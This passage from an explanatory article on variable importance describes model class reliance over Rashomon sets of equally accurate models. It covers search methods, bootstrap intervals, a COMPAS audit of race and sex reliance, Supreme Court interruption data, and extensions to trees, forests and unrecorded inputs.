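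A scientist has to choose between asking whether an input adds information beyond the others and asking how strongly the best prediction responds to that input, even if related inputs carry much of the same information. The importance of the best predictor measures the first. For the second, Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a correction by Verdinelli and Wasserman, which divides the importance by the variance left in X1 once X2 is known. In the linear example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, the square of X1's true weight. The correction is hard to estimate accurately, especially when the other inputs nearly determine X1 and the analyst divides one small number by another.

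If the inputs are closely related, it is often better for any of these purposes to evaluate groups of inputs rather than single ones. Zhao and Williamson compared their two methods on 611 HIV viruses with about 800 features, many of them correlated. Both methods ranked the same three groups of features highly, but their lists of the most important single features only partly overlapped.

| Decision | Target | Measure | Linear example | Main risk |
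|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a deployed model | The fitted model | Model reliance on held-out records | 3 (a difference of 2) | Part of the score may come from records that cannot occur |
| Stop collecting an input | The training procedure, with the data available | Refit importance, recomputed after each removal | 0.19 | Overlapping inputs each look dispensable |
| Learn whether an input adds information about the outcome | The best predictor | Refit importance with strong models, half the conditional difference, or Sobol-MDA | 0.19 | Poor models give wrong values and misleading intervals |
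| Learn how strongly the best prediction responds to an input | The best predictor | Importance divided by the variance X1 has once X2 is known | 1 | Estimates are unstable when X2 nearly determines X1 |

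## Checking other models that predict equally well

In the linear example, retraining without X1 gave the model 1.9x2, which has a loss of 1.19 and a reliance on X1 of 1. A lender that drops X2 instead gets the model 1.9x1. Its loss is also 1.19, but swapping X1 raises the loss to 8.41, so its reliance on X1 is 7.07. The best model, x1 + x2, has a reliance on X1 of 3.

All three figures are correct, but none alone describes how much a good model has to rely on X1. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers with the same data can reach conflicting conclusions in this way. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

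### The range over all good models

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of reliance over all the models that predict well. The analyst first chooses a class of models, a reference model f_ref and a margin ε (a number here, not the noise term). The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class with

e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε

Model class reliance (MCR) is the range of model reliance in this set, from the lowest value (MCR−) to the highest (MCR+). For linear models in the example, with x1 + x2 as the reference, the range for X1 is as follows.

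| Margin | Highest loss allowed | MCR− | MCR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.23 | 3.91 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.52 | 5.14 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 6.08 |
| 0.19 | 1.19 | 1 | 7.23 |

Models with a loss within 1% of the minimum have reliances ranging from 2.23 to 3.91. The range is wide because the inputs are close substitutes, so moving weight from one to the other reduces accuracy only slightly.

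Retraining the same kind of model on new samples would not reveal this range. If the lender fits linear models by least squares to many samples of 1,000 records, about 95% of the models have a reliance between 2.5 and 3.5. Least squares selects the most accurate model for each sample, so it rarely produces one near 1.9x1 or 1.9x2. Another analyst could still choose such a model, for example by dropping an input that is expensive to collect.

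The analyst has to judge how large a margin to allow, and Fisher and colleagues use about 10% of the reference model's loss in their examples. They recommend fixing the reference model in advance, either by taking a rule already in use or by training one on separate data. If the reference model isn't the best in the class, the Rashomon set is larger than it would be with the best model as reference, so the range of model reliance is at least as wide.

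### Reading the two ends

If MCR+ is low, the lender can drop the input without losing much accuracy. For example, if MCR+ is 1.05, swapping the input raises the loss of any good model by at most 5%. Entering one well-chosen value for everybody raises the loss no more than swapping does, so the lender can stop collecting the input and the loss will rise by at most 5%, whichever good model it uses.

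If MCR− is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input, so the lender should measure it accurately. A model that ignores X1 has a reliance of 1, so the Rashomon set cannot contain one. In the example, MCR− falls to 1 only when the margin reaches 0.19, the refit importance of X1.

When MCR− is near 1 and MCR+ is high, accuracy doesn't determine whether the lender should use the input. The lender can then decide based on other factors, such as cost or whether it can explain the model to applicants.

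Much of the range's width can come from information that the inputs share. At a margin of 0.19, conditional model reliance ranges from 1 to 1.64, compared with 1 to 7.23 for the unrestricted version.

Both ends of the range depend on the model class. In the earlier example where the outcome is X1² plus noise, the true function has a reliance of 5, but every linear model has a reliance of exactly 1, so both ends are 1 for the linear class. A low MCR+ among linear models therefore doesn't rule out a more accurate nonlinear model that depends heavily on the input.

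### Searching for the two ends

A class usually contains infinitely many models, so the analyst can't compute the reliance of each. Fisher and colleagues turn the search for MCR− into a series of easier problems. Let T be the highest loss allowed.

1. Choose a weight γ and find the model with the lowest value of γ × original loss + switched loss. Call this lowest value h.
2. Every model's switched loss is then at least h − γ × its original loss. If h isn't negative, dividing by the original loss shows that every model with a loss of at most T has a reliance of at least h/T − γ.
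3. Adjust γ to make this bound as high as possible. If the model found in step 1 has a loss above T, raise γ, and otherwise lower it. Halving the interval of possible values each time gives a binary search.

The table shows the search in the linear example with T = 1.05.

| γ | Loss of the model found | Lower bound on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
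| 20 | 1.02 | 1.33 |

When γ is 9, the model found has a loss of almost exactly 1.05 and a reliance of 1.52, so the bound can't be improved.

To find MCR+, the analyst minimises the original loss plus a negative multiple of the switched loss, which favours models that predict badly after the swap. This is often much harder than minimising with positive weights, where step 1 amounts to ordinary training on an enlarged data set containing both the original and the swapped records. A negative weight can create many local minima, and a search may get stuck in one of them.

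| Models | Finding MCR− | Finding MCR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | easy | easy |
| Kernel models, squared error | moderate | moderate |
| Others with a convex loss | moderate if useless inputs can't improve predictions | possibly infeasible |
| Neural networks | unsolved | unsolved |

Kernel models predict from a record's similarity to a set of stored records, which lets them fit curves and interactions. For the first two rows, both losses are quadratic in the model's parameters, and standard methods can find the global minimum even with a negative weight.

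### When the class is wrong

The range estimated from a sample can be too narrow because a good model exceeds the limit by chance, or too wide because an overfitted model falls under it. Fisher and colleagues account for sampling error with a bootstrap. They draw records with replacement from the data, recompute both ends of the range, and repeat this 500 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the MCR− values to the 97.5th percentile of the MCR+ values.

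They tested whether such an interval contains the reliance of the conditional mean function when the analyst has chosen the wrong class. The true function of two correlated inputs was

x1 + 2x2 − c(x1² + x2²)

where c ranged from 0 to 0.5, but the analyst used only linear models. The samples had 400 or 800 records, of which 200 or 300 went to training the reference model. The margin was a tenth of the noise variance. For comparison, a standard bootstrap trained a new linear model on each resampled data set and took percentiles of those models' reliances.

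The MCR intervals reached the intended 95% coverage up to c = 0.3 and fell short from c = 0.4. The standard intervals fell short from c = 0.3. The MCR intervals were typically two to four times as wide, which accounts for part of their better coverage.

The failures occurred mainly because the population range for linear models often did not contain the true function's reliance. Sampling error was a smaller problem, since at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained that population range in every setting. Larger samples generally made coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

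### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and US judges use scores of this kind when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. Its formula is secret, so an outside auditor can't swap its inputs. But ProPublica, a news organisation, had published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Fisher and colleagues used these to train models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended.

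They kept the 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, because the other groups were too small. They grouped race and sex as "inadmissible" inputs, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" ones. They used 500 defendants to define a class of kernel models, train the reference model and set the margin at 10% of its cross-validated loss. They computed the estimates from the remaining 2,873.

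| | Race and sex | Age, priors and charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Ratio of losses after retraining without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, whereas scrambling the other three inputs raises it by at least 77%. Measuring the reference model's reliance or retraining could not have given such an upper limit. The ratio of 0.94 means the model trained without race and sex predicted new scores slightly better.

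The two estimated ranges don't overlap, but their bootstrap intervals do, between 1.62 and 1.73. Fisher and colleagues treat a COMPAS reliance below 1.77 on the admissible inputs as inconsistent with the data at the 5% level, but the bootstrap interval supports this only below 1.62. The value of 3.61 is the highest in the class, even including models that predict badly, because the class limits how sharply predictions can change. COMPAS could therefore rely on these inputs more than the range suggests.

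Applying these results to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded stand-ins for them. Nobody can test this assumption without the COMPAS formula. The reliance ratio would be undefined for COMPAS, because COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error and so has an original loss of zero. The assumption makes more sense for the average COMPAS score among defendants with the same five recorded inputs.

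Proxies cause a second problem. COMPAS is known not to use race explicitly, but it may use inputs related to race. Prior offences may be one such input, because arrest rates differ between groups in ways that need not reflect who commits crimes, particularly for drug offences and misdemeanours. The audit counts all reliance on priors as admissible. If COMPAS scored defendants on priors alone, its reliance on race would be 1, even if one group had more recorded priors and so received higher scores. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an input is admissible. The audit supports the conclusion that race and sex add little to the prediction of COMPAS scores once age, priors and charge are known.

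### Interruptions at the Supreme Court

In *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, Vebman (2023) extends model reliance to opaque decision-makers, including people, by replacing the fitted model in the definition with the conditional mean of a decision-maker's choices. A model trained on past decisions approximates this mean.

The application is about what influences how often US Supreme Court Justices interrupt the advocates who argue before them. The data are transcripts since 1982, divided into 677,294 exchanges of at least four utterances between one Justice and one advocate. The outcome is the number of interruptions per 1,000 words the advocate speaks. The inputs are the advocate's gender, experience (the number of cases they argued in the period), and alignment (whether the Justice eventually voted for their side).

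An earlier study of such transcripts had compared average interruption rates and reported a clear and consistent gender effect. Vebman fitted a separate linear regression for each of 21 Justices, using a robust method that limits the influence of extreme values. Such values are common because the advocate says a median of only 28 words per exchange, and one interruption in 28 words is a rate of 36 per 1,000. Ten Justices interrupted women significantly more than men, and one interrupted women significantly less. For 12 of the 21, the estimated gender effect was smaller than one interruption per 1,000 words.

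Reliance puts gender and experience on the same scale, that of the loss. Their regression coefficients can't be compared to see which matters more, because gender is a yes-or-no input and experience is a number of cases. Vebman swapped each input across all pairs of a Justice's exchanges and measured reliance as the difference in squared error. Eleven Justices relied most on gender, seven on alignment and three on experience. Among the Justices then on the Court, Roberts had the highest reliance on gender (1.03), apart from Thomas, who interrupts so rarely that his estimate is unreliable. Sotomayor's reliance on alignment was slightly higher than Roberts's on gender, at 1.13.

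These rankings are fragile. For the conditional mean, the difference can't be negative, yet 10 of the 63 estimates are. Vebman attributes this to errors in the fitted models, which probably arise because the robust regression gives extreme exchanges little weight, while squared error gives them a great deal. The result for Roberts is 1.03, with a gender coefficient of 1.23. For a yes-or-no input, the average squared change in predictions can't exceed half the square of the coefficient, or 0.76, so the rest of the 1.03 must also come from errors in the model's predictions.

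Vebman also reports no margins of error for reliance and uses only one model per Justice. In Blackmun's model, reliance was 0.18 on gender and 0.13 on experience, but another regression that predicts equally well could easily reverse that order. A Rashomon set for each Justice would show which rankings hold for all good models.

### Forests, trees and pools of trained models

In 2020, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding extended the method to random forests in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*. They estimate MCR+ by modifying an existing forest in two steps.

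1. Wherever a split on X1 would divide the records in the same way as the current split, use X1 instead.
2. Replace each tree with whichever tree in the forest makes identical predictions on the data and relies most on X1.

To estimate MCR−, the search removes X1 wherever possible instead. Neither step changes a prediction on the original data, so the modified forest is exactly as accurate on that data as the first one. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records. However, the search doesn't use the margin, so it misses forests with slightly different predictions, and the true range can be wider.

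Small decision trees allow a more complete search, because a program can list every good tree. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists them in order of quality and can stop at any point. It ranked inputs by how much worse the best trees became without each one. On one data set, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, while the ranking from the best 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation for the best 100 trees was at least 0.7 on 17 data sets, so a fairly short list may often be enough. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) doesn't guarantee a complete list, but it regularly finds almost all the good trees with far less time and memory.

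An exact Rashomon set generally can't be computed for neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trains a pool of networks and keeps those that perform close to the best. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) does something similar with software that automatically tries many types of model, then compares the reference model's top three inputs with those that rank highest in most of the good models. As with the repeated least-squares fits, training may never produce the most extreme models, so such a pool can prove that good models disagree but not that they agree.

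*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) searches more systematically, saving the 1,000 best logistic regressions that use only a few of the available inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 strongly correlated inputs, the inputs with the highest reliance across the saved models closely matched those that truly affected the outcome. The paper measures reliance by removing an input's contribution instead of swapping its values, so its scores aren't comparable with model reliance.

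Most of these methods stay within one model class, although the definition allows several. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search across classes and their training settings together. They use a statistical model to predict which untried settings would give a loss within the margin. They found that importance scores could vary substantially between classes, and question the common practice of interpreting data through a single class.

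### From a range to a distribution

The range can also change greatly with small changes in the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a data set of 124 records 500 times and listed the good decision trees each time. The number of trees varied from ten to more than 10,000. For one input, the range of reliance in difference form was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a model can predict well without relying on the input, while the second suggests that every good model relies on it.

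Their alternative is to average over the resamples.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Compute the reliance of every model in the set on the input.
3. For each value k, record the share of models with a reliance of at most k.
4. Repeat with new samples and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of reliance instead of two extremes. In four simulations with known answers, intervals from this distribution contained the true function's reliance on new data sets about 95% of the time. The intervals were also more stable than MCR across independent noisy data sets, with a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for MCR (1 would mean identical intervals).

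Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. LINC00486, a gene not previously linked to HIV, ranked first, with a reliance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. MCR alone would not have identified it as important, because the gene's MCR range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples.

The 78.4% is a share of models, not the probability that the gene matters, and it depends on how many trees of each kind the class contains. More than a fifth of the distribution is at or below zero, so some good models don't use the gene. The finding is a reason to study LINC00486 in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that good predictions require the gene.

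### Inputs that nobody recorded

Every range so far covers only models that use the recorded inputs. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) ask how much the best predictor would rely on an input if it could also use unrecorded inputs.

Suppose a lender's records don't include applicants' income. At each level of income, the best predictor is some function of the recorded inputs. If the lender assumes that each of these functions has a loss below some limit when applied to all applicants, then they all belong to the Rashomon set with that limit. The range of reliance over this set, widened to allow for sampling error and differences between income groups, contains the answer with high probability.

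In tests on four data sets with an artificially hidden input, the intervals contained the true reliance more than the intended 80% of the time. But these tests used the correct loss limit and allowance for group differences. In practice, an analyst has to guess both, and can at best report how the conclusion changes with those guesses.

The paper does this for data on 10,459 credit applicants, where the strongest input is a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best small decision tree is wrong for 29% of applicants, and every near-optimal tree relies on the score. If the error limit rises to 32%, the range of reliance includes zero, even with no allowance for group differences. This shows only that the data don't rule out a replacement for the score, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that other inputs could easily replace it. The bank would still have to find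 a replacement and test it.
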